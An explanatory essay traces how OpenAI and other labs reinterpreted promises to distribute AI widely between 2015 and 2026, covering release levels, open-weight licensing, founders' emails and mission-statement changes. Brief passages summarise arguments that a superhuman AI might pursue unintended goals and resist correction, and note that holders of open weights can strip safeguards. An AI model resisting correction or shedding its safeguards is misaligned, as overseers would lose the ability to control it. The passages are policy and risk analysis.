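# How AI Labs Reinterpreted Their Promises of Broad Distribution, 2015–2026

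## Ways of releasing an AI model and four meanings of "democratize AI"

AI companies have promised since the mid-2010s to spread their technology widely. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders wrote that AI should reach people as broadly and evenly as possible. Within two years Microsoft and Google were speaking of "democratizing AI", and Meta, Stability AI and Hugging Face later used the same language. Over the following decade far more people came to use AI, while the largest companies tended to release less of their strongest models. Judging whether the companies kept their promises requires terms for both what they promised and what they released.

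### What the holder of a model's weights can do

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that applies them. During training, a computer adjusts the weights little by little until the model gives good outputs on a huge body of text, images or other data. Producing the weights takes a great deal of data, hardware and money, but anyone with access to them can copy them by downloading them.

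Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it on their own machines without the maker's knowledge, train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), examine its inner workings, remove its safeguards and pass on copies. The maker cannot recall a copy once it is out. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that downloadable models are better for research, but that their makers struggle to track misuse and users can more easily disable controls such as content filters. The weights of a very large model are of little use to most individuals, though, because few own the hardware needed to run it.

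Most businesses use commercial models through an API (application programming interface). The customer's software sends requests to the model on the maker's computers and receives answers, usually for a fee and always under the maker's rules. The customer may be able to fine-tune the model through the API but never receives the weights. The maker can log requests, limit their number, cut a customer off, or change the model. Outsiders can still learn about the model through the API, within limits the maker sets. Solaiman mentions that people used a testing tool from EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models this way. Policy researchers call this controlled access "structured access". It appeals to companies worried about misuse, but it leaves customers who have built a business on the model dependent on the maker.

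### Solaiman's gradient, from secret to fully open

Developers can release AI models in several ways, though people often describe models as simply "open" or "closed." Solaiman, who worked at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, studied systems that developers had publicized between 2018 and 2022 and arranged the release options in six levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example, by its first release |
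|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Larger versions step by step | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through a website or app | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| API | Requests from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BigScience's BLOOM |

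Staged release fits the scale a little awkwardly because it is a schedule, not a kind of access. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, after which anyone could download the full model. Systems also move between levels. OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 as a hosted product and added API access seven months later. At several of these levels, a developer can also limit access to approved users.

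A system's place on the scale reflects the access its maker intended, which may differ from the access people end up with. Stability AI, a British company, began with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. *Democratising AI* (Elizabeth Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes two more cases. Google researchers published a method for imitating a particular style or subject in generated images but withheld the code for fear of misuse, and within 11 days one person had reproduced the method on Stable Diffusion. Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, and a week later they were on a public file-sharing network. Seger and colleagues call that leak predictable and sensibly conclude that people should judge a restriction by its likely effect, not its stated purpose.

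According to Solaiman, releasing a system openly lets outsiders audit it and keeps a few rich companies from making every decision about it, but also makes harmful uses harder to control. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be released more openly, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. The most open systems came from small organizations founded on the principle of openness. Solaiman allows that stronger models may need more caution. But the pattern would look much the same if companies were protecting something valuable, so it isn't enough to determine their motives.

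### Open-weight and open-source

Companies often describe a downloadable model as "open source". In software, the term has a settled meaning, which includes giving the public the source code in the form a programmer would want for changing the program. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the software definition, found that nobody had a clear answer to what the equivalent form was for AI. Weights alone are not enough, since they do not show how the model was made.

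*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* (2024), published by the Open Source Initiative, requires that users be free to run a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make this possible, developers must supply the weights, the complete source code for processing the data and training the model, and information about the training data (InfoQ, 2024). The data requirement was the contested part. Developers need not publish all the data, only enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Even so, Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, said this goes well beyond what most AI companies offer, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

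An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its maker withholds information about the data and code or its licence restricts use. An open-source model meets a fuller standard that also covers data, code and licence terms. Many models advertised as open source are only open-weight, and the best-known dispute over this label concerns the licence of Meta's Llama models.

### What a company may mean by "democratize"

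The gradient describes what a company releases. Seger and colleagues, most of them AI governance researchers, identified four different things companies mean when they say they are democratizing AI.

Democratizing the use of AI means making AI tools cheaper, simpler or more widely available so that more people can use them. Stability AI said that Stable Diffusion would let billions of people make art in seconds.

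Democratizing AI *development* means letting more people take part in designing and building AI. Sharing weights helps, as do computing grants, education and tools that need no programming. A good example is BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. More than 1,000 volunteers built it with French government funding, and Hugging Face coordinated the work.

Democratizing *profits* means that the money AI earns reaches people beyond the companies that own it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in 2021 that it would be a failure if most of the value went to "a handful of companies in the West Coast of the United States". Taxation is the obvious way to share profits. Another is the "Windfall Clause", a proposal that AI firms bind themselves in advance to donate a meaningful share of their profits if they ever exceed about 1 percent of the world's economic output.

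Democratizing the governance of AI means giving more people a say in decisions about it, including who may use it and how. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that access to artificial general intelligence, its benefits and its governance ought "to be widely and fairly shared". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Ways to share governance include legislation, public consultation and citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lottery to mirror the population. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) cites as first steps Meta's Community Forums, which put policy questions to groups of users, and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment in drafting a model's principles with public input.

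A free chatbot can democratize the use of AI without democratizing its development, governance or profits. Anyone with an internet connection can ask it for help with a sum or a letter to the landlord, so use spreads, perhaps very quickly. But users cannot inspect the model or build a different one from it. They have no vote on what it will refuse to do, whether it stays free, or when the company withdraws it, and any profits go to the owner. Releasing the weights opens up development but leaves the other three largely unchanged. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended the open release of Stable Diffusion by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity" in control of powerful technology. Yet one company decided to release the model, and Seger and colleagues remark that Mostaque did not address who should make such a choice.

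The four aims can also conflict. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain from an AI tool for discovering drugs, and others could use it to find new toxins. If the public, properly consulted, preferred to restrict the tool, democratic governance would require less democratic use. Seger and colleagues therefore give governance priority over the other three aims. They recommend that anyone who only means "make available to everyone" say "broad accessibility" instead of "democratization". Companies have mostly ignored this good advice.

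### The slogan at Microsoft and Google, 2016–2017

The phrase spread through the industry as a sales message. In a September 2016 conference speech, *Satya Nadella: Microsoft Ignite 2016*, Microsoft's chief executive said the company had set itself "a goal of democratizing AI" and compared the moment to the invention of the printing press. Nadella named four ways to reach the goal: agents (the voice assistant Cortana), applications (Office 365 and Dynamics 365), services (AI building blocks for developers) and infrastructure (Microsoft's cloud, Azure). A companion page, Microsoft's *Democratizing AI*, promised to take AI "from the ivory towers" and offered developers, through APIs, the same components that Microsoft used in its own products. The message was partly competitive positioning. Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft, Google, Facebook and the Chinese search company Baidu were hiring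 AI researchers so fast that analysts suspected them of hoarding talent.

Two months later, Microsoft tied the slogan to OpenAI. Its announcement, *Advancing our ambition to democratize artificial intelligence* (2016), said that the two organizations shared the ambition of making AI accessible to everyone and that OpenAI had chosen Azure as its primary cloud platform. It also introduced a service for building chatbots, whose customers would pay for the computing they used.

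In March 2017, Google announced that it was acquiring Kaggle, an online community of more than 800,000 data specialists. In *Welcome Kaggle to Google Cloud*, Fei-Fei Li (2017) described democratizing AI as lowering the barriers to entry for "the largest community of developers, users and enterprises". Scot Petersen (2017), in *Google Joins Chorus of Cloud Companies Promising to Democratize AI*, traced the phrase to Salesforce's Marc Benioff and noted that Li had launched a paid machine-learning service on the same occasion. In a later announcement, *Cloud AutoML*, Google looked back on its "mission to democratize AI" and reported more than 10,000 business customers. The new product let firms with little expertise train their own image-recognition models and run them on Google Cloud.

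These claims had some substance. Google had released TensorFlow, its software for building AI models, as open source in 2015, and anyone could use it without becoming a Google customer. The cloud services let ordinary firms do work that had previously required a specialist team. In Seger and colleagues' terms, the companies were spreading the use of AI and a supervised kind of development. By democracy they mostly meant a larger market, and they did not offer to share profits or decisions.

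Researchers have also used the word loosely. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) reports one author's review of papers on language technology and machine learning that took democratization as a theme. It found that 75 percent did not state the purpose of democratization and 59 percent did not state how it would happen.

### Is wider access democratic?

*What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, by Diana Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, argues that using "democratize" to mean widening access is simply a mistake. In the 1950s, American parents could buy their children a science kit containing real uranium, and few people now regret the rules that ended that access. The paper defines democracy as a fair and equal way of making collective decisions, of which access is at best a part. Promising to spread AI's benefits does not make the usage correct, because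 somebody still has to decide what counts as a benefit and who gets it.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022) is sometimes cited in the same context, but it opposes something different, the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich objects that such participation answers no real need for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that create injustices of its own, produces moral oversights, and is the wrong remedy for the unfairness that prompts the demand. He would rather make the public bodies that already carry out collective decisions more democratic. If he is right, neither polling users nor giving them a free product would make a company's conduct democratic. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), Annette Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues answer sceptics more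 generally. They grant that democratization may have drawbacks but consider eight common arguments against it to be misconceptions.

Access to AI may matter a great deal even if it is not democracy. Ting-an Lin, in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, points out that people without access to digital technology lose opportunities in education, work and politics, and that AI could widen the gap. Lin's best example is a Google system that screens diabetic patients for an eye disease that can cause blindness in India, which has far too few eye doctors. The system can save a patient's sight even if nobody voted on it. But Lin adds that wide use also spreads a system's errors, as when an algorithm common in American hospitals directed fewer resources to Black patients. Lin also warns of "democracy washing", in which the attractive label keeps people from examining the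 practice underneath. It still seems right that access is a real good and that a company deserves credit for providing it.

### The main releases in order

- **February to November 2019:** OpenAI releases GPT-2 in four stages.
- **June 2020:** OpenAI offers GPT-3 through an API and keeps the weights.
- **May 2022:** Meta shares OPT-175B with researchers.
- **August 2022:** Stability AI publishes the weights of Stable Diffusion.
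- **November 2022:** OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public, free of charge.
- **February 2023:** Meta offers LLaMA to approved researchers, and the weights soon leak.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI launches GPT-4 without publishing its weights, size or training methods.
- **July 2023:** Meta makes the weights of Llama 2 available for download, including for most commercial use.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

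## What OpenAI promised in 2015 and why its founders thought it safe

OpenAI introduced itself on December 11, 2015, in a short post by Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its research director. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator. People who accuse OpenAI of breaking its founding promise are usually referring to this post. The post's wording is weaker than its reputation suggests, and its firmest promise concerns patents.

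### What the announcement committed OpenAI to

Much of the post consists of aims. OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". This goal rules out very little, since almost any decision can look like the most beneficial one to the people making it.

OpenAI's founders wrote that they believed AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". They did not say who would distribute it or how widely, and "as possible" leaves the limit to whoever judges what is possible. But they clearly hoped to spread AI itself, which is different from spreading the income or convenience it produces.

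The post comes closer to stating a policy when it discusses publication. Researchers would be "strongly encouraged", but not required, to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, so OpenAI remained free to withhold some of it. The list does not include trained models. The policy was also less unusual than the company's name suggested. Bostrom (2016) observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already presented their latest work regularly and sometimes released the code.

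OpenAI promised without any such softening that its patents, "if any", "will be shared with the world". A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but the owner must publish the invention to get one. A company can instead keep a method secret and not patent it, so OpenAI could honor this promise without disclosing anything. The founders also said they would "freely collaborate" with other institutions and expected to work with companies to deploy new technologies, which allowed for commercial partners from the start.

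OpenAI announced that its funders had committed $1 billion, the only figure in the post, and that it expected to spend a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted a much bigger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and offered to cover whatever others did not give. According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, far short of the $1 billion announced.

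Journalists described a firmer promise than the founders had written. Fortune (2015) reported on launch day that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available.

### The open-source clause in the certificate of incorporation

OpenAI had filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware three days before the launch. It attached a copy to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it sent to the attorney general of California as a charity holding assets there. The certificate's third article gives the corporation's purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and adds that it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

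This wording is weak. "Seek to" requires effort, not a result, and the article doesn't explain when open-sourcing is "applicable" or who decides. But it has much more legal force than a blog post. Under the fifth article, the corporation's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to the purposes in the third, and none of it may benefit a director or any private person. A regulator could hold OpenAI to those purposes, whereas nobody could enforce the blog post's belief about the spirit of liberty.

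The certificate could also be changed. The bylaws filed with it made the directors the corporation's only members and gave members the vote on amendments, so the directors could rewrite the clause that bound them, within whatever limits charity law set. The bylaws allowed for one to seven directors.

### Two versions of the distribution sentence

The sentence on distribution survives in two versions. On OpenAI's website it now ends "as possible". The earliest copies end "as is possible safely".

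Popular Science's *New 'OpenAI' Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk*, written moments after the post went up, has the longer ending. Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the whole text with the same ending for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology. Two reports from the next day, AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, also quote the longer ending.

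OpenAI seems to have shortened the ending to "as possible" within six days of publishing the sentence, and perhaps within hours. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015), dated December 11, already has the shorter ending. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted it on December 17 in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). The earlier date is less certain because the Kurzweil page may have been edited later.

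The word "safely" seems to have been a late addition. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles the founders' messages that became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI's own posts. In drafts of the opening paragraphs exchanged on December 8, Musk and Altman both wrote of disseminating AI technology "as broadly as possible", without "safely". The word was added in the three days before the launch and removed soon after it. Neither edit comes up in the emails from those weeks, and there is no evidence of a motive.

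Removing "safely" still changed the meaning, because the word had given OpenAI an explicit reason to hold AI back. The nearest thing to a warning left in the post is a remark that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly". The edit to the post is easy to confuse with OpenAI's later removal of "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, which Fortune (2026) traced year by year.

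### Why many AIs seemed safer than few

Musk had said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Giving it to everyone might seem an odd response, and the technology journalist Steven Levy put the problem to Musk and Altman in an interview published with the launch: if Levy were "Dr. Evil", wouldn't OpenAI be empowering him? Musk said that the founders had debated this quite a bit. Their answer, in the passages that Slate Star Codex reprints, comes to this:

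1. AI will probably surpass human intelligence. Altman expected OpenAI's own work to do so.
2. The outcome to fear most is one AI, or one owner, vastly stronger than everyone else. If that AI goes wrong or Dr. Evil gets hold of it, nothing can counteract it.
3. AI can be an extension of individual human will, so what it does will depend on what its users want.
4. Most people are good, and acting together they already contain the few who are not.
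5. If very many people have AI, the AIs of the good majority will likewise stop the occasional bad actor.
6. A company like Google has shareholders to enrich. A nonprofit does not, so it can afford to make its work available to everyone.

The conclusion is that the safest policy is to spread AI as widely as possible. The fifth step also assumes that the many AIs have "about the same capabilities", as Brockman spelled out a few months later in a draft reply to a magazine.

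The founders made the same argument in private. In a May 2015 email in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Altman wrote that he thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. In June he proposed using the technology for individual empowerment, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Musk wrote in April 2016 that the wise course was to make sure no single company or person controlled AI's power, and gave this as the reason for creating OpenAI.

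The argument draws strength from the ordinary case for checks and balances, and it doesn't require anyone to trust a particular owner, including OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was still making a version of it in 2026. But nearly every step of it was open to dispute, and critics began attacking it within a week.

### Whether anyone could control or match a superhuman AI

Musk and Altman assumed that people would be able to use a superhuman AI and discussed only which people would. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander replied that if Dr. Evil turned out to be using one, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because somebody would have worked out how to control it. Computers follow their instructions even when those differ from what the programmer meant. Google Maps, despite its excellent engineers and millions of users, still occasionally suggested driving off a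 cliff. Google could patch the program, but a system more capable than its makers might have goals they never intended and might resist the patch.

Alexander also doubted that there would be many AIs of similar strength. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had shaped this debate, he described a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from well below human ability to far above it in about a month. The first such system would then have no peers to hold it back. His evidence was mostly an analogy with evolution. It took about twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. If intelligence beyond a certain point is mainly a matter of scale, computers might make a similar advance quickly.

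That is suggestive at best, since we can infer little about the pace of engineering from the pace of evolution. AI has advanced over years, with several companies close behind one another, which is nearer to the gradual case. Alexander granted that OpenAI's approach "makes the most sense" in that case, so long as people can also control the systems.

### Whether sharing would reward the careless

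The objection that has held up best does not depend on a sudden leap in AI ability. Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as it takes to be sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Dr. Good hopes the best researchers will join the careful side and give it a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can take the design and run it without the tests. Alexander concluded that openness lets the most careless person in the world set the pace of AI development.

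Bostrom made the argument more carefully a few months later. By openness he meant promptly releasing all relevant source code and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. Suppose a safety mechanism can only be built once the rest of an AI is complete, and building it takes six months. A developer with a long lead can pause for that long and stay ahead, but a developer whose rivals have the same code would fall behind, and among many rivals at least one will probably go ahead without safeguards. The same problem arises if the mechanism makes the AI run a hundred times slower. The argument requires only close competition and a safety measure that takes time or reduces performance, both of which are plausible.

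Bostrom was also unconvinced that many AIs would keep one another in check. Attack may be easier than defense in some fields. If engineering a destructive microbe becomes cheap while protecting against one remains very expensive, giving more people access makes a release more likely, even if most of them mean well. Nor does having many AIs guarantee that any of them will look after human interests, just as competition among many humans did little to protect the other hominid species. Openness could also make the AIs more alike, because laboratories that share code will share its flaws, so the systems meant to restrain a faulty AI might have the same fault.

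He did construct a version of the founders' argument that works. In it, developers give their AIs different goals, no AI or coalition is strong enough to take over, and the AIs compete for human customers as companies do. But this version works only if a state is powerful enough to enforce the law on the AIs, a condition Musk and Altman had not mentioned.

### Whether sharing the code would share the power

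Bostrom pointed out that once code is public, the remaining differences between developers come from hardware and data. Influence would then depend on existing wealth and would not be distributed as evenly as OpenAI hoped, although one might still prefer this to rule by whichever laboratory got lucky.

Bostrom uses a deliberately simple model to illustrate the effect of openness when ideas, not hardware, are the bottleneck. In the model, building the AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. A person working alone for *y* years finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. For a group of *n* people who pool their work, these probabilities are *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*) and *q*^*k*, so the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed as a person working alone.

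For illustration, take *r* as 0.1, a single year of work and a group of ten. If five ideas are missing, the group is about 13,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all. If only one is missing, the group is less than seven times as likely to find it. Secret development resembles the first case and favors large organizations, because each group must find everything itself. Open development resembles the second, because everyone shares the other ideas and needs only the last. Openness could thus make it more likely that a very small group ends up in control, the outcome Musk and Altman wanted to prevent.

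### Weighing monopoly against catastrophe

Alexander thought the founders had misjudged the stakes. He considered the harms an AI monopoly might do and found none comparable to human extinction. He noted that Microsoft had once looked unbeatable, until Apple and Google overtook it. He argued that the poor would get AI too, because software costs almost nothing to copy, and that governments could break up a company that grew too strong. He would prefer constitutional government to Google taking over the world, but he did not think even a Google takeover would be a harm on the scale of extinction.

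Bostrom passed too quickly over a possibility between an annoying software monopoly and extinction, which is that a small group holds power over everyone else for a very long time. A government can break up a company only while the government is stronger. He did count a lower chance of this outcome as a real advantage of openness. He also argued that outsiders can find safety problems that developers have talked themselves out of seeing, and that developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to cut corners. He added that early openness might create lock-in if companies made commitments they could not easily back out of later.

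He thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the near term, but that openness about code and science could make the final race more dangerous in the long term. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, instead proposed different levels of openness for different types of information. Companies could be open about their goals and forecasts, publish papers and data fairly freely, and avoid releasing all the code needed to run a human-level system. She suggested publishing the part of the code that specifies what an AI is trying to achieve, so that the public could judge it, but not the part that makes the AI good at achieving it. She also wanted the leading companies to agree on guidelines for what each should share; OpenAI had not published any in 2015.

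### The emails of January 2, 2016

OpenAI's founders had heard these objections from a competitor by the start of 2016. Demis Hassabis led DeepMind, the Google-owned AI laboratory that OpenAI existed largely to counterbalance. According to the trial exhibit in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), he wrote to Musk on January 2 that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to Alexander's essay and asked for Musk's counterarguments.

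Hassabis had a stake in the matter. On the day of the launch, Altman had told Musk that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff. But Alexander, who made the arguments, had no such stake.

Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman. In the *OpenAI Email Archives* version, Sutskever answered 48 minutes later. He accurately summarized the essay as arguing that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware, and he did not dispute this. He wrote that as AI came nearer, it would "make sense to start being less open". The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short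 and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

The founders had already considered holding work back. In June 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that there would be an ongoing conversation about what to open-source and what not to, and Musk answered "Agree on all". Sutskever's email follows from Altman's plan that November to write into the bylaws, and mention in employment contracts, that the board must consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

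The recruiting motive was also there from the start. Brockman had wanted the launch post to appeal to the researchers OpenAI hoped to hire, and Musk told Altman on December 8 that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". OpenAI could not match the largest salaries, but it could offer openness. Bostrom explains that openness attracts scientists because they build their reputations by publishing, and that the most talented young ones have the most to gain. A laboratory that wants to hire them therefore has a reason to be open that is unrelated to the public good.

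The recruiting remark shows that the founders saw sharing research as useful for a limited time, while the people they were recruiting had read that it was part of what a nonprofit does. It does not show that the founders were insincere about safety, since a policy can serve two purposes and they repeatedly made the safety argument in private emails.

### What the public heard

In March 2024, after Musk had sued, OpenAI published part of this exchange to show that he "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". The exchange is fairly good evidence of what Musk understood, although he gave only a one-word reply to an email that made several claims. The main text of OpenAI's post ends the quotation just before the words about recruitment.

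It is not evidence about the public, because the public could not read it. OpenAI's announcement in December 2015 said only that researchers would be encouraged to publish. But Altman told Levy, in the interview that Slate Star Codex quotes, that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". He said that others might adapt OpenAI's work without sharing the result, but that OpenAI's own work would be open. He mentioned no exception for dangerous technology, although he had told Musk of a plan for one three weeks earlier. This spoken promise was the least guarded of 2015, and it went further than the founders intended.

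The founders soon became more careful. In March 2016 a Wired fact checker asked whether it was accurate to say that OpenAI was giving away all its research. According to the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Brockman proposed answering that giving it away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. In either case, his answer said, OpenAI would give away "all the benefits" of its research. Musk approved the answer, which did not mention recruitment. Wired may have printed something different.

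Official documents also shifted from spreading AI to spreading its benefits. The mission statement in OpenAI's 2016 and 2017 tax filings, which Fortune reprinted, sets the goal of spreading "AI's benefits" "as widely and evenly" as possible. The company's 2017 registration in California has the same wording and adds that OpenAI "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way", which is much less than sharing code. The interpretation of "open" as sharing AI's benefits therefore appeared in public, though little-read, documents well before the 2018 Charter.

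OpenAI's clearest public notice that it had not promised to release everything was a mission page from when it had 60 full-time staff. OpenAI wrote there that it expected, in the long term, to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". The same sentence begins with a commitment that was not in the launch post: "We will not keep information private for private benefit". Because OpenAI named one acceptable reason for secrecy and ruled out another, this is a better standard for judging its later conduct than "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

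## From sharing the technology to sharing its benefits, 2018–2025

The mission page that ruled out secrecy for private benefit also changed what OpenAI meant to distribute. In 2015 the founders had wanted to distribute AI itself broadly and evenly. On the page, OpenAI wrote that it would build safe AGI and ensure that "AGI's benefits are as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Open Philanthropy, whose *OpenAI — General Support* lists a $30 million grant to OpenAI in March 2017, kept a copy of the page. The page probably dates from 2017, since OpenAI counted 60 researchers and engineers on it and had reported 52 employees for 2016.

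A company can share a technology's benefits without sharing the technology, as when a drug company sells a medicine cheaply in every country without revealing the formula. The company keeps control of the technology and decides what counts as a benefit. The founders' safety argument had relied on many people having AI of similar strength, so that the well-meaning majority could restrain the rest. Receiving only AI's benefits does not give people that ability.

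OpenAI also said on the page that it wanted to stay ahead of others because a leading laboratory can influence the conditions under which AGI is created. A laboratory that shares everything it learns will find it hard to keep a lead, so this aim conflicted with open publication even apart from safety concerns.

### What OpenAI committed to in the 2018 Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left the board. The Charter defined OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and added that OpenAI would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this. By this definition, OpenAI could succeed without sharing its technology or even building AGI.

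The first group of principles has the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", but the text below it does not describe any distribution. OpenAI commits to using whatever influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". The word "evenly" no longer appears. If a few people gained enormously from AGI and everyone else gained a little, all of humanity would benefit, but the benefits would not be evenly distributed.

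The Charter's clause about undue concentration of power is the main limit on such an outcome, and people could use it to defend either publishing a strong model's weights or withholding them. Publishing them might mostly help whoever owns the most hardware, as Bostrom had argued about code, while withholding them leaves the power with OpenAI. The Charter contains no test for when concentration becomes undue, and OpenAI did not name anyone outside the company to decide.

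In its most specific commitment, OpenAI said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. This is the clearest sign that OpenAI's leaders cared more about the outcome than about owning the technology. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was value-aligned, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements.

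In the Charter's last group of principles, OpenAI committed itself to providing "public goods" that help society on the way to AGI, and wrote that "today this includes publishing most of our AI research". It expected safety and security concerns to reduce its "traditional publishing" and make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. The commitment is to public goods in general, and publishing is only the current example. OpenAI could later stop publishing its models and methods, publish safety reports instead, and still comply with the Charter.

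### Whether advance notice excuses a change

OpenAI can fairly say it gave public notice of the change before it withheld a major model. Whether that notice was enough depends on what OpenAI had promised and to whom.

Giving notice doesn't normally cancel a promise. Someone who promises to lend a friend a car and withdraws the offer a month ahead has still broken their word, even though the friend has time to hire one. But people expect an organization to revise its policies, and mainly ask that it do so openly. The launch post and the certificate of incorporation were so loosely worded on publishing and open-sourcing that they come closer to a policy, which the Charter openly changed. Altman's remark in the launch interview that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone was much more like a promise, and the Charter contradicts it.

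Those who acted on the earlier statements before the Charter appeared in April 2018 have the strongest grounds for complaint, because later donors and employees could read its forecast first. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects the nonprofit's tax returns, shows contributions of $13.8 million in 2016 and $33.2 million in 2017. Researchers had also joined before the Charter, and the founders' emails show that they were using openness to recruit them.

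In the notice, OpenAI forecast that safety and security would reduce its publishing, but did not mention protecting its lead or revenue. The Charter neither repeated nor withdrew the mission page's pledge against secrecy for private benefit. It is therefore a reasonable defense for withholding something dangerous, but not for withholding something because it was valuable. If announcing a change first were enough to justify it, a company could escape any commitment by publishing a new one.

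### The mission statement in OpenAI's tax returns

American charities must describe their mission each year in Form 990, a public tax return. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), compares OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024. He points out that they carry legal weight, because the tax authority can use them to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose and deserves its tax exemption.

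| Tax years | What OpenAI would do | What it would share |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | "help the world build safe AI technology" | Benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible"; its "plans and capabilities", openly |
| 2018, 2019 | Same | Benefits only, in the same words |
| 2020 | Same, with "humanity as a whole" cut to "humanity" | Same |
| 2021 | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Same |
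| 2022, 2023 | Same, with the aim of building AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Same |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | Nothing specific |

The returns confirm the main changes. Civic Intelligence, a website that publishes data from nonprofits' returns, reproduces the 2016 statement. The statement's last sentence says that OpenAI is building AI "as part of a larger community" and wants to share its plans and capabilities openly. That sentence is missing from the 2018 data in Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. OpenAI signed the 2018 return on November 15, 2019, so it dropped the sentence well after it published the Charter and eight months after it created a company to take investors' money. The Charter had not given notice of this change, because a laboratory can publish less research for safety reasons without sharing less about its plans.

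In its 2020 tax return, also on Civic Intelligence, OpenAI still wanted to help the world build safe AI. By 2021 it intended to develop and deploy the AI itself. In Seger and colleagues' terms, OpenAI no longer spoke of spreading AI development, only of spreading what came from it.

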